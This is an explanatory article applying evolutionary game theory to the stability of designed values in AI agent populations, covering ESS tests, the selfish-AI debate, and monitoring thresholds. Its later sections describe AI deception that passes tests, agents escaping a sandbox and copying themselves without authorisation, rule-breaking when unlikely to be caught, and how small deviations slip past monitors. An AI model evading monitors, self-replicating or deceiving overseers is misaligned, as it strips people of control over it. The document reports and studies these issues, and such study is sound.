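# Whether Values Designed into Populations of AI Agents Can Be Evolutionarily Stable

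## What evolutionary stability means for a designed value

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematics of populations in which the success of one behaviour depends on how common the others are. Biologists developed it, mostly in the 1960s and 1970s, to explain animal behaviour. Economists, philosophers and sociologists then adopted it because beliefs and norms also pass from person to person, and some spread better than others. More recently, researchers have applied it to artificial intelligence (AI), especially to AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision and increasingly interact with other programs.

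Suppose a developer releases a thousand agents with the same moral code, a set of rules that limits what an agent may do in pursuit of its goals. The agents trade, negotiate and share out work. Customers keep the ones that serve them well and drop the rest. The developer copies the good performers, retrains some agents and rewrites the instructions of others, while a rival releases its own variant. Will the code still be there after a hundred rounds of this? If agents without the code earn slightly more, and agents that earn more are copied more, the share of agents with the code will shrink each round, even if nobody wants to remove it.

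The code in this example is a designed value, meaning a goal, rule or preference that a developer, a user or the agent itself has put into the agent. Most AI safety work is about whether an agent follows such a value. Evolutionary game theory has exact tests for a separate question, whether the value stays common once agents multiply and change.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the two conditions

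The usual test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two agents meet, and each chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table gives the points an agent earns.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 5 | 1 |

Game theorists write T (temptation) for the 5, R (reward) for the 3, P (punishment) for the 1 and S (the sucker's payoff) for the 0. The dilemma exists whenever T > R > P > S. These numbers are customary, and Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) uses the same four to test strategies that current language models write. A player scores more by defecting whatever the partner does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Yet two players who both defect get only 1 point each, while two who both cooperate get 3 each.

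A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Mutual defection is the only one in this game. But Nash equilibrium is too weak to guarantee that a population is stable, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) shows. In a software version of that example, two agents that both use a new data format earn 2 points each, and every other pairing earns each agent 1. A population in which everyone uses the old format is in Nash equilibrium, since a lone switcher still earns 1. But the switcher earns as much as the others, so selection doesn't remove it. Once two switchers meet, they earn 2 each, and the new format takes over.

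In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) asked why animals of the same species so often fight with restraint. Male snakes, for instance, wrestle without using their fangs. The accepted explanation was that restraint is good for the species. Maynard Smith and Price doubted that this was enough, and looked for a strategy that benefits the individual animal. The same doubt applies to AI agents. We can't expect them to keep a moral code just because everyone would be better off if they all did.

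They gave two conditions for an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS). Write E(J, I) for the payoff to an agent that plays J against a partner that plays I. Strategy I is an ESS if, for every other strategy J:

1. E(I, I) ≥ E(J, I), so that no mutant does better against the population than the population does against itself; and
2. where these two are equal, E(I, J) > E(J, J), so that the population does better against the mutant than the mutant does against its own kind.

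A mutant here is any agent whose values differ from those of the population, whether through an error, a revision, retraining or a competitor's design. The conditions are ordered as they are because mutants are rare. If mutants make up a small share ε of the population, an ordinary agent earns (1 − ε)E(I, I) + εE(I, J) on average, and a mutant earns (1 − ε)E(J, I) + εE(J, J). When ε is near zero, the (1 − ε) terms determine which agent earns more, and the ε terms matter only if the (1 − ε) terms are equal.

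Unconditional cooperation fails Condition 1. In a population of cooperators, each earns 3, but a single defector would earn 5, so the condition would require 3 ≥ 5. Defectors keep their advantage as they multiply, even though they have fewer cooperators to exploit. When a share x of the population cooperates, a cooperator earns 3x and a defector earns 1 + 4x, so the defector is ahead by 1 + x at every mixture.

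### From payoffs to growth

The two conditions only describe a contest between a population and a rare intruder. How shares change over time takes an equation, and the standard one is the replicator equation. If x is the share of a type, f its average payoff and f̄ the average payoff of the whole population, then

dx/dt = x (f − f̄).

Types with above-average payoffs grow as a share of the population, and types with below-average payoffs shrink. Some authors divide the right-hand side of the equation by the average payoff, f̄, which changes the speed but not the direction. When the population updates in separate rounds, a type with payoff f has new share = old share × f / f̄.

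Suppose the thousand agents are now all unconditional cooperators except for ten defectors. If points alone decide who gets copied, the ten become about 17 after one round, 74 after four and 287 after seven. They pass half of the population in the ninth round, and after the twelfth about 971 of the thousand agents defect. By then, average earnings have dropped from 3 points to about 1.1. Income from elsewhere slows the defectors' growth but does not stop it. If every agent also collects 10 points a round from business in which nobody can cheat, the defectors' share grows by about 15 per cent in the first round instead of 66.

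The appendix to *Why multilingual, and how to keep it* states the theorem that an ESS is an asymptotically stable fixed point of the replicator equation, meaning that the population returns to it after a small enough disturbance. Such a fixed point is not always an ESS, however, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the fit between the static definitions and the dynamics imperfect at best.

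The equation has no term for mutation, and a type with a share of zero cannot grow, so any uniform population stays as it is forever, including one made up entirely of cooperators. A developer who watches a thousand identical agents keep their code for a hundred rounds has therefore learned very little about its stability, which is tested only when agents with different code are also present.

*Heterogeneous responsiveness to environmental stimuli* points out that both the ESS and the replicator equation also assume an infinite population in which partners are repeatedly drawn at random. Real populations of agents are smaller and meet less randomly. Zúñiga Bolívar works with populations of twelve. In a group that size, a superior mutant can die out by chance and an inferior one can take over. Finite populations with recurring mutation therefore need a further test, stochastic stability, which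 is discussed with the economy of agents with written constitutions.

### Ties and drift

If a mutant does exactly as well as the population's strategy, both against that strategy and against other mutants of its kind, the population's strategy is neutrally stable. No rare mutant does better, but some can spread by random drift. Maynard Smith and Price's results include an example. They programmed five fighting strategies and simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing. "Retaliator" uses harmless conventional tactics and escalates only when its opponent does. "Mouse" never escalates and runs away if its opponent does. Neither escalates against the other or against its own type, and the average payoff is 29.0 in all four combinations. Maynard Smith and Price call Retaliator an ESS and note that Mouse does equally well, but by the strict second condition on the next page of their paper, Retaliator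 is only neutrally stable.

The difference matters because of a third strategy, "Prober-Retaliator", which behaves much like Retaliator but occasionally attacks unprovoked and continues if the victim does not hit back. Against Retaliators it scores 26.9, less than the 29.0 they score against each other, but against Mice it scores 56.7. With a share m of Mice among the Retaliators, a rare Prober-Retaliator scores 26.9 + 29.8m, which exceeds 29.0 once m passes about 7 per cent. The Mice do no harm themselves, but once enough of them have drifted in, an aggressor that the population could previously keep out can invade.

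An AI population can lose a rule in the same way. As long as nobody cheats, an agent that cooperates and punishes cheaters earns the same as one that only cooperates. A revision that drops the unused punishment rule therefore doesn't affect an agent's earnings, and no measure of performance will detect it. Such a revision can spread without giving any advantage. In a population of a thousand equally successful agents, each has the same chance of being the ancestor of all later ones, so a neutral revision in one agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking over. If one neutral revision appears per round, a complete takeover will happen once every thousand rounds on average.

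Drift is sometimes harmless. Two constitutions with different wording may lead to the same behaviour, and it hardly matters which prevails if both keep out the same cheats. In an evolutionarily stable set, the proportions of the types can drift, but every mixture of them drives out types from outside the set. This is often the more sensible target for a developer, because the aim is to preserve behaviour rather than wording.

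In some games, too, no code under which every agent always takes the same action can last. Suppose two agents contest a resource worth 2, and each either fights or yields. When both fight, the winner gains 2 and the loser suffers an injury worth −4, so fighters average −1 each. A fighter takes the full 2 from a yielder, and two yielders get 1 each. Either type can invade a population made up of the other. The only ESS is to fight half of the time or, at the level of the population, a half-and-half mixture of fighters and yielders. Rock-paper-scissors has no ESS at all. Whether a stable code exists thus depends partly on the agents' situation, and a developer may find that no wording of a code would make it stable.

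### How many mutants a population can take

An ESS is guaranteed only to repel *some* positive share of mutants. The largest share it can repel is its invasion barrier. Hofbauer and colleagues proved in 1979 that a strategy is an ESS exactly if it has a barrier above zero that holds against every kind of mutant. But one often wants to know how large the barrier is.

A coordination game shows how to calculate the share of mutants a stable strategy can withstand. Agents use one of two protocols. Two agents on protocol A earn 3 each, two agents on protocol B earn 2 each, and agents on different protocols cannot do business and earn 0. If everyone starts on A and a share ε switches to B, the A agents earn 3(1 − ε) on average and the B agents earn 2ε, so A stays ahead as long as ε < 0.6. If everyone starts on B and a share ε switches to A, B stays ahead as long as 2(1 − ε) > 3ε, or ε < 0.4. Both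 protocols are therefore evolutionarily stable, but A can withstand mutants making up as much as 60 per cent of the population, compared with 40 per cent for B.

In biology a mutation usually starts in one individual, so any barrier above zero protects a large population. A single software update, however, can change hundreds of agents overnight. Suppose all thousand agents use protocol A and a faulty release moves 650 of them to B. The remaining A agents earn 1.05 on average and the B agents 1.30, so B takes over even though it is the worse protocol. The barrier then protects B. Moving 350 agents back to A is not enough, because B again earns 1.30 against 1.05. Moving 450 back is enough, because A then earns 1.35 against 1.10 for B.

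The barrier can also be too small to be useful. If protocol B paid 297 and protocol A still paid 3, A would still be an ESS, but its barrier would be only 3/300, or 1 per cent. Converting eleven of the thousand agents at once would be enough for B to displace A. For a designed value, one therefore has to know both whether it is evolutionarily stable and how many agents can change together, which depends on how many share a supplier, a base model or an automatic update. The barrier, as usually defined, also concerns only one kind of mutant at a time. The Mice and the Prober-Retaliators show that two kinds can invade together when neither could alone.

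### Heredity, mutation and fitness in AI agents

The mathematics of evolutionary stability requires types that carry over from one round to the next, a source of new types, and a rate at which each type becomes more or less common. It does not refer to genes, and AI agents have counterparts for all three requirements, though these counterparts behave differently from the biological originals.

Heredity is whatever carries a value from an agent to its successors, such as model weights or a file of instructions. Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, simulates an economy of 100 farms run by language-model agents. Each farm has a constitution, a moral code in natural language that the model reads when it decides. When farms die, the survivors compete for the vacant places, and each new farm receives the constitution of the farm that won its place. Heredity is messier on Hugging Face, a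 public platform where developers take a published model, train it a little further (fine-tuning) and publish the result. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models there and treated each model's metadata, such as its labels for licence, language and task, as a kind of DNA. Models from one family were much more alike than random pairs.

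Mutation is any change to the inherited value, and in the same data it does not follow the biological pattern. Laufer and colleagues found that sibling models are more alike than parent and child. Developers who fine-tune the same model tend to change it in the same way. If changes were random, siblings would be less alike than parent and child, because a child would differ from its parent only by its own changes, while two siblings would differ by both sets.

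Their licence figures are the closest these data come to showing what happens to a moral code as it is passed on. Some licences, such as the one for Google's Gemma models, forbid certain uses and oblige developers to pass the terms on with every derived model. In 320,065 observed inheritances, the licence changed 14.98 per cent of the time, mostly from restrictive terms to permissive ones and sometimes in apparent breach of the original. If the rate were the same at every step, about 44 per cent of lines would still have their original licence after five generations. A licence label does not guide a model's conduct as a value would, and the data cannot show whether the permissive models also spread better. But they do show that a rule written to be inherited can be lost through the choices of the people who copy it, before selection plays any part. Directional mutation also creates a problem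 for the ESS test, which assumes that mutants are rare. When many developers make the same change independently, mutants are no longer rare, and the invasion barrier becomes the relevant measure.

AI agents can also pass on what they learn while working. HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network, stresses in its account of a paper on "evolvable AI" that such systems could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for a lucky random mutation. In the farm economy, the agents revise their own constitutions based on recent results, and new farms inherit the revised text. Values can also spread without any agents being copied. Chassang suggests that this happened when AI agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026 and some of them persuaded others to join in. He compares this process to the spread of memes and leaves it out of his model for simplicity.

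The fitness of a type of agent is the rate at which people or systems copy, adopt or keep using it, relative to other types. In the farm economy, fitness is the amount of produce a farm invests in expansion. A farm cannot invest what it gives to humans, so generosity directly lowers its fitness. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) defines fitness as a model's score on an alignment test, on the assumption that developers reuse models that score well. Models inherit their parent's beliefs, and mutation represents fine-tuning, a changed mix of training data, or training on human feedback. Each belief has one number for how good it looks on the test and another for how much good or harm it does. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it looks good but does harm.

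Selection then works on the test score alone, so the outcome depends on how closely that score correlates with the values it is meant to measure. With a perfect correlation, no deceptive beliefs survived. With no correlation, deceptive beliefs were expected to make up a quarter of the total at the start, and after selection they made up 34.7 per cent on average over 50 runs. Stronger selection mostly produced the same end state sooner. These were abstract beliefs drawn from a bell curve, so the percentages are not estimates for any actual model. The mechanism is more general, because a developer who selects for apparent good values gets the values themselves only to the extent that the test can tell the difference.

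### Who chooses, and what stability is worth

Unlike genes, designed values spread through the choices of three parties: developers and firms, users, and the agents themselves. Developers and firms write the codes, decide which model to build the next one from, and withdraw models that embarrass them. Users choose among the products and instruct them. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models 512 users who each choose an AI assistant and give it a general direction, with less successful users imitating more successful ones. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) considers an AI that helps its users keep cooperating, which can last only while people want that help. Agents have a choice when they are allowed to rewrite their own instructions, as on Chassang's farms.

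Developers, users and the agents themselves select for different things. A code that passes every developer test can still lose its users money, and a code that users like may be the first thing an agent trims when it revises its instructions to raise output. "Stable" therefore means stable under a particular way of choosing. The choosers may imitate a neighbour or work out their best reply rather than follow the replicator equation. Both processes come up again in the discussion of moral codes that agents negotiate. If a single developer controls all copying, it may restore the original code whenever the agents' code drifts. Researchers disagree about whether AI agents are under natural selection or something closer to livestock breeding. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, consider the distinction useful but hard to apply in governance until someone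 attaches measurable thresholds to it.

A stable value can also be a bad one. In a population where everyone defects, each agent earns 1 and a lone cooperator earns 0, so condition 1 holds. Universal defection is therefore an ESS, although each agent earns only a third of what it would if everyone cooperated. Its barrier is the highest possible because defectors earn more than cooperators at every mixture. Chassang proves the corresponding result for the farms, where a population of purely selfish agents, who send nothing to humans, is evolutionarily stable. Protocol B in the coordination game is a milder case. It is the worse standard, but it can withstand up to 40 per cent of the population switching to the better one.

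Once defection has taken over a population that plays a one-shot game with random partners, a developer cannot restore cooperation by releasing agents that always cooperate, because they lose ground to defectors whatever their share of the population. A lasting design for cooperation has to change the game, for example by having agents meet the same partners again or letting them see what a partner is like before they act.

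## Whether AI agents are bred or left to natural selection

If customers and developers choose which agents get copied, selection favours traits that please them, which may include a moral code. Agents that copy themselves with nobody in charge would instead be selected for how many copies they make. Since 2023, philosophers, biologists and economists have argued over which situation AI is in, and whether human choice is enough to protect a designed value.

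### Hendrycks's case for selfish AI

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, bases the pessimistic case on two premises. The first is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the measures that would restrain it. The second is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are right, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, even if some developers build altruistic ones.

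He bases the first premise on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, heredity and differences in success. These conditions closely match what the stability tests require. AI agents vary because companies adapt them to different tasks. Their features carry over because companies copy designs that work, and the more useful designs spread while others disappear.

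The second premise draws on biology, where animals mainly help relatives and others that can return the favour. Hendrycks doubts that such conditions will hold between humans and AIs that surpass them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, defines selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. An AI can be selfish in this sense without a bad motive, for example by helping people build a more intelligent successor that they happen to understand less well.

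Hendrycks's argument bears most directly on moral codes when he discusses what he calls side-constraints. A company gives its agent a goal, such as planning a marketing campaign, and adds "don't break the law". A less responsible company writes "don't get caught breaking the law" instead. The second agent can do everything the first can, and it can also break the law. It may seldom do so, but it has an advantage whenever breaking the law would be profitable and go unnoticed. For example, if an illegal shortcut earns 100 and the fine is 1,000, an agent that weighs fines against profits takes the shortcut whenever its chance of getting caught is below 10 per cent. A population of law-abiding agents would then fail the first ESS condition.

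Hendrycks expects human control to weaken in small steps. In his scenario, overseers check an agent's work carefully at first, but after months without a correction, the company drops the checks to save money. Later it gives the agent vaguer tasks, a bank account and authority over other agents. Once AIs develop the next AIs, generations could follow one another within minutes, and the original designers' intentions would matter less with each one. Hendrycks calls this scenario speculative and far from certain. As remedies, he proposes careful design of agents' motives, limits on their actions, and institutions that reward cooperation.

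The side-constraint example shows that following a rule can have disadvantages, but not that selection will eliminate the rule. That depends on how often someone catches rule-breakers and what happens to them then, which is what much of the later debate is about.

### Domestication

In their 2025 philosophy paper *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. The conditions don't specify who selects, or for which traits. Dog breeding also meets them, since dogs vary in temperament, puppies inherit it, and some dogs leave more offspring than others. Yet breeding has made many dogs meek and obedient, because humans kill aggressive animals or keep them from reproducing.

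Boudry and Friederich conclude that Hendrycks's argument switches between two meanings of "natural selection". He uses the minimal definition, which includes breeding, to show that AI is under natural selection. He then predicts selfish AI from what happens under blind selection, where nobody has a goal in mind. Hendrycks explains in an appendix that he ignores the difference because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that it doesn't affect whether Lewontin's conditions hold, but they think it greatly affects which traits will spread.

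They describe the difference using the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of "Darwinian spaces". He places populations along several dimensions rather than simply asking whether they evolve by natural selection. The dimensions include how faithfully individuals copy themselves, whether small changes in design bring small changes in success, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Populations that score high on all of them are paradigm cases of natural selection. Human empires are a marginal case because they grow and shrink but do not clearly reproduce. Most computer viruses are also marginal because they copy themselves without varying.

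AI development differs somewhat from typical natural selection. Most animals inherit only from their parents, but AI companies borrow ideas from competitors, so a system can inherit features from several lineages. Designers also make large changes instead of small random ones. Most importantly, people use some foresight both in creating variants and in choosing among them. Boudry and Friederich consider the choosing more important, because even random variation can lead to docile agents if people select for docility.

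These differences make AI less likely to slowly evolve an elaborate instinct for self-preservation, but borrowing and large leaps also make a moral code easier to lose quickly. An instinct may take thousands of generations to build, while a developer can delete a moral rule in one edit, and competitors can copy the edit. The selectors' wish to keep the code could protect it.

Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. Most house cats choose their own mates, so they are only partly domesticated. Animals that escape and breed on their own "go feral", and AI systems would do the same if they copied themselves without supervision. So far, humans have decided which AI systems to develop, approve and release. GPT-5, for example, did not arise from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild. Boudry and Friederich stress that domesticated AI can still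 be dangerous, since an army could fully control an AI's reproduction and breed it to be lethal.

They also consider an agent that works out which traits its selectors want and pretends to have them. They answer that such an agent must already be selfish to hide its selfishness, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. They add that deception would count as Darwinian only if each generation were slightly more selfish than the last without the designers ever noticing and reacting, and that they know of no compelling reason to expect this.

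The reply works against a scheming agent, but not against harmful beliefs that survive selection without any scheming. Eicher's simulation showed that such beliefs can survive merely because they look good on a test.

### What markets reward

The companies Hendrycks describes are all run by humans, so a defence of domestication has to deal with competition. Each firm may want safe AI and still cut corners because its rivals do. Boudry and Friederich answer with the history of two dangerous technologies, aviation and nuclear power. Flying has become much safer even though airlines compete fiercely, partly because of better engineering and regulation and partly because passengers avoid unsafe airlines. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Nuclear power is now among the safest energy sources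 by deaths per unit of energy, even counting accidents, although early critics predicted that competition would erode its safety.

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than planes or reactors. A reactor can fail in a limited number of well-understood ways, such as a loss of coolant, and regulators can work through them. General-purpose AI can fail in many more ways, some still unknown. Engineers also understand how planes and reactors work, while deep learning systems are largely opaque even to their makers. But Boudry and Friederich don't think these differences make selection blind, since breeders shaped animals for millennia without knowing about genes.

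Passengers could punish Pan Am because everyone could see what had happened. The aviation case therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one drawn from it: competition protects a value if customers both care about it and can tell who has it. An airline that skipped inspections for years without a crash would have had lower costs and the same reputation.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in PNAS on "evolvable AI", systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. According to the abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment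 and human control erodes. In ecosystem scenarios, selfish replication reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry equates the distinction between breeding and natural selection with his own between domestication and going feral. He recounts two of the paper's examples, Tierra and the Darwin Gödel Machine. Tierra is a digital environment in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, without anyone choosing among them. Parasites appeared, and so did parasites of the parasites. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a more recent system, keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks one, has a language model write a new version, and tests that version on programming tasks.

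Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step closer to an ecosystem. Boudry objects that humans wrote the tests that largely decide which agents reproduce. He is right that humans control the selection, but the tests measure coding ability. If an agent in such a system carried a moral rule that slowed its coding, selection would remove the rule even if humans had complete control. If the rule made no difference to coding, it could disappear through random drift, because breeders preserve only the traits that affect their choice.

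The main objection to the analogy in the PNAS paper is that farmers breed animals for traits such as milk or fur, which have no effect on whether the farmer stays in charge. By contrast, developers will probably select AI for cognitive capacity, which may itself weaken control, according to a diagram caption in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. Boudry replies that chess computers have grown far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. This is good evidence that skill does not bring a desire to dominate, but it is weaker evidence about an agent that writes software and has internet access, because the skills developers select for there include some that would help it get around a monitor.

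They also doubt that there is a breeder. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can copy and alter it cheaply. Even if the company selected for docility, a platform may later select for engagement or getting past content filters, and attackers select for offensive capability. Boudry calls this breeding by many breeders, which is how people normally domesticated plants and animals; no central programme produced medieval crops. He adds that varied selectors should produce varied AIs, as they did with dogs, rather than one selfish type. Where bad actors breed harmful AI, the harm comes from human intentions, much as it did when tobacco companies designed addictive cigarettes.

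This seems correct about blind selection, but it still allows designed values to lose out when people do the selecting. Suppose developers copy agents with a certain code 10 per cent more often than agents without it, and platforms then keep agents with the code at a 15 per cent lower rate. Over a full round, the agents with the code multiply by 1.10 × 0.85 = 0.935 relative to the others, so their share of the population falls. People make every choice in this example deliberately, but the developers' preference for the code is weaker than the platforms' preference against it.

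The two sides disagree less about feral AI. An imperfect attempt to contain an evolving population selects most strongly for the ability to evade containment, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this, and in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) he notes that smallpox is the only infectious disease humans have eradicated. He expects an arms race rather than a catastrophe, because defenders have held computer viruses in check for decades. This comparison is weakened by his earlier paper with Friederich, which lists most computer viruses as marginal cases because they have no source of variation.

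### What a breeder can see

In July 2026, PNAS published a short version of Boudry's objections with a response, *Reply to Boudry*, in which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even controlled breeding can go wrong. Breeders of increasingly complex AI can judge only its "phenotype" (its outward behaviour), they argue, and behavioural tests have limited power to find rare catastrophic failures. A trade-off between usefulness and controllability makes this problem worse.

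Selection by testing hardly distinguishes between an agent that always keeps a rule and one that breaks it very rarely. Suppose an agent breaks a rule once in every 100,000 tasks on average. A developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no violation. If the developer then releases a thousand copies and each does a hundred tasks a day, there will be one violation a day on average.

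Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that until recently all breeders selected for visible traits without knowing the underlying genetics, as dog breeders did for thousands of years when they chose dogs by behaviour and appearance. This shows that breeding by phenotype can work, but not that it avoids rare failures. Boudry and Friederich's own paper mentions potato varieties that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again.

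He also argues that what looks like deception by a language model is an imitation of the deceptive people in its training data. A moth's misleading wing pattern serves the moth's genes, because their future numbers depend on whether it works. In his view, the spread of a language model in use doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. This is plausible for one conversation with one copy of a model, but doubtful for a whole line of models. If users prefer a model that flatters or misleads them, and the developer builds the next version to keep those users, the tendency has helped itself spread. This can happen even if no copy has an interest in the outcome.

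Müller and colleagues cite two studies to show that the danger is close. In one, AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and in the other, language models copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting security holes. They concede that this ability did not evolve, but argue that it opens the way to the ecosystem scenario. Commenters on Boudry's post raised the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox, an isolated test environment. Escaped agents are beyond a breeder's control, but they would evolve only if some variants copied themselves more than others over many rounds.

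The PNAS paper invokes the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious harm. Boudry replies that the principle ignores the harm of doing without a technology, and he blames it for deaths from air pollution where fear held back nuclear power. Even so, he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The two sides now disagree mostly about how near the ecosystem scenario is. They agree that humans are still selecting, but how well humans can select remains an open question.

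### Machines that make machines

The economists Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, address this question with a model of a competitive market. Profit-seeking firms buy the machines, and no machine competes with humans directly, so the setting is more favorable to humans than the one in Hendrycks's story.

The economy produces output from hardware and a fixed supply of electricity, and doubling both inputs doubles the output. Each unit of output can become either new hardware or a good for people to consume. Hardware lasts for one round, so each machine has to produce one successor on average to keep the stock constant. Production is efficient when it leaves as much as possible for people to consume after the hardware is replaced.

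The firm decides how much electricity each machine gets, but software in the machine determines how its output is used. The software has a single setting, h. The first h units of output become new machines, and the rest become consumption goods. New machines run the same software as the machine that made them. Ely and Szentes have in mind robots that build robots and the present use of AI to train AI.

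A larger economy can leave less for people, as an example with invented numbers shows. (Its formula is simpler than the paper's conditions allow.) Suppose H units of hardware, sharing all the electricity, produce 4H/(1 + H) units of output, and replacing each unit of hardware takes one unit of output. One unit of hardware then produces 2, of which 1 replaces it and 1 goes to people. No other amount of hardware gives people more. Two units produce about 2.67, which leaves 0.67 for people. Three units produce 3, all of which goes into replacements, so people get nothing.

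Ely and Szentes study Walrasian equilibria, in which prices balance supply and demand in every market. They call such an equilibrium evolutionarily stable if market forces contain the spread of deviant machines whenever the software of a few machines changes slightly. This is close to the ESS test, except that here the spread is contained by prices.

The defence works under perfect transparency, when buyers know each machine's exact software and the price depends on it. A machine that makes too many machines and too few consumption goods becomes cheap, and firms give it a smaller part in production. It then reproduces too slowly to hold its share and eventually disappears. Ely and Szentes prove that the efficient outcome is stable in this case.

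In the model, if buyers see only a noisy signal of each machine's performance, the efficient outcome becomes unstable, however accurate the signal. The only stable equilibrium left is one in which machines produce only more machines and humans consume nothing.

A machine whose software differs slightly from the efficient version has a slight reproductive advantage. Its signals are almost the same as an efficient machine's, so the market penalizes it very little. Both the advantage and the penalty shrink as the deviation gets smaller, but the penalty shrinks much faster. For a small enough deviation, the advantage always outweighs the penalty. A better signal only means that the deviation has to be smaller.

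This result seriously weakens the claim that selection by profit-seeking humans favours what humans want. No firm in the model wants self-promoting machines, and nobody is careless or malicious. But unlike Boudry and Friederich's domesticated AI, each machine in the model determines how many successors it has and passes its software on to them. A defender of domestication could say that these machines are not fully domesticated, and that the remedy is for humans to install the software in every new machine. The result would then support keeping AI out of the production of AI, or inspecting what it produces.

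The Marginal Revolution post *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* welcomes the attempt to model such claims but suggests changing some assumptions. It proposes replacing constant returns with rising costs, which would make it harder for machines to keep reproducing, and letting humans offer machines better contracts. The post takes destroying a mutant on detection to be the only human strategy in the paper, but the paper's firms respond through prices and electricity. The model does lack a regulator and a developer who can recall a faulty version.

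The speed of the takeover also matters. A deviant that makes 1 per cent more machines than the others, with no resistance from the market, needs about 700 rounds to grow from one in a thousand to half of the population. With a smaller advantage, it needs proportionally longer. If developers replace all software from a clean original every fifty rounds, the instability may never matter in practice.

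### How often a monitor must catch a deviant

The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from any of these papers. Suppose a deviant agent gets copied faster than an ordinary one by a factor of 1 + c, and that in each round monitors detect and discard a share d of the deviants. Relative to the ordinary agents, the deviants multiply by (1 + c)(1 − d) per round. The designed value holds if

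(1 + c)(1 − d) < 1, which is the same as d > c/(1 + c).

If deviants have an advantage of 10 per cent (c = 0.1), the monitors have to catch more than about 9 per cent of them in each round to stop them from spreading. If the monitors catch 12 per cent, the number of deviants halves about every 21 rounds. If they catch 5 per cent, ten deviants among a thousand agents grow to half of the population in a little over 100 rounds. Monitoring can therefore work even if it misses most deviants in each round, provided that the detection rate stays the same for every deviant.

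Ely and Szentes's result shows why monitoring may not keep a designed value stable. Suppose smaller deviations are harder to detect, so that a deviant with advantage c is detected at rate d = 20c². A deviant with a 10 per cent advantage is detected at a rate of 20 per cent and dies out. One with a 2 per cent advantage is detected at a rate of only 0.8 per cent and spreads, as does any deviant with an advantage below about 4.8 per cent. Monitors five times as sensitive would lower that limit to about 1 per cent, but not to zero. If detection fell only in proportion to the advantage, with d = 2c, the value would hold against deviants of every size.

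Small deviations can also add up. If monitors compare each new version with the current population, ten successive steps of 4 per cent amount to an advantage of 48 per cent over the original, though no single step looks alarming. If they compare each version with the original design, the drift stops at about 2.4 per cent, because beyond that point the added risk of detection outweighs the gain in copies. A developer who relies on monitoring should therefore keep the original design and test new versions against it.

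The formula leaves out several things that matter:

- Monitors also discard innocent agents. If they wrongly remove 5 per cent of the ordinary agents per round, they have to catch more than 13.6 per cent of deviants with a 10 per cent advantage.
- New deviants keep arriving. If one agent in a thousand turns deviant each round and monitors catch 12 per cent, deviants settle at about 3 per cent of the population and never disappear.
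- Deviants differ in how easy they are to catch. Among deviants with the same 10 per cent advantage, a variant that monitors catch only 2 per cent of the time grows by 7.8 per cent per round, while the others shrink. This is the antibiotic problem in miniature.
- The advantage c may depend on how common the deviants are, as it does in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defectors earn less as they run out of cooperators.

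A developer needs figures for c and d to use such a condition, but hardly anyone collects them at present. Rana and Singh propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that would supply some of the missing information. It would assess whether a system can "become a lineage" by checking whether it can create new instances of itself, whether its prompts, memories or tools persist, whether it can change them, whether anything selects among the results, and whether it has access to the outside world. They cite an agent called Continual Harness, which refines its own prompt, skills and memory during a continuous run, as a sign that such checks are urgent.

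Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, model merges and reward models, and would tie release to explicit limits. For example, an agent could not acquire cloud computing on its own or deploy itself without supervision, and developers would have to be able to revoke every variant. These limits, most of them prohibitions, would keep agents in the breeder scenario but wouldn't measure whether the breeder is succeeding. The lineage records could be used to estimate c, because they would show which variants leave more descendants. To estimate d, a developer could plant agents with known faults and count how many the monitors catch. This estimate would probably be too high, since faults that someone knows how to plant are easier to find than those nobody has thought of.

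## Agents built to return cooperation for cooperation

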